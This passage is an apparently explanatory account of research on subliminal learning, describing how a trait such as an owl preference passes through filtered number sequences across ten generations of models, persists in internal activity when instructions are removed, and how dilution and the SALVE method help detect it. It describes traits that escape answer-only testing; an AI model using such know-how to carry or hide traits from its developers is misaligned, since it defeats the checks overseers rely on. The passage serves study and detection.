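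A trait can also survive many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started three chains with teachers that mentioned owls in every test answer. Each later model was a fresh copy of the same 7-billion-parameter base model, fine-tuned only on number sequences from the previous model. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, an average decline of about 10% per generation after the first. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had chosen two of the three teachers because a large share of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

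When Vo and colleagues removed the default background instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the original teachers'. The researchers also measured how a tenth-generation model's activity differed from the base model's when the instructions were present. Shifting the base model's activity in the direction of that difference made it mention owls, even without the instructions. A developer who tested only the models' answers under one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

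Mixing in other data weakens the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes tests that replaced varying fractions of 10,000 biased number sequences with random numbers or with sequences from an unbiased teacher. The student's preference for the animal grew with the share of biased data. The paper also tested SALVE, a method that searches for a written prompt describing what a dataset teaches. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of biased data that began to change the student's behavior, so it could help developers find hidden traits before training. The added data were all numbers, so the tests don't show how much ordinary real text would give the same protection.
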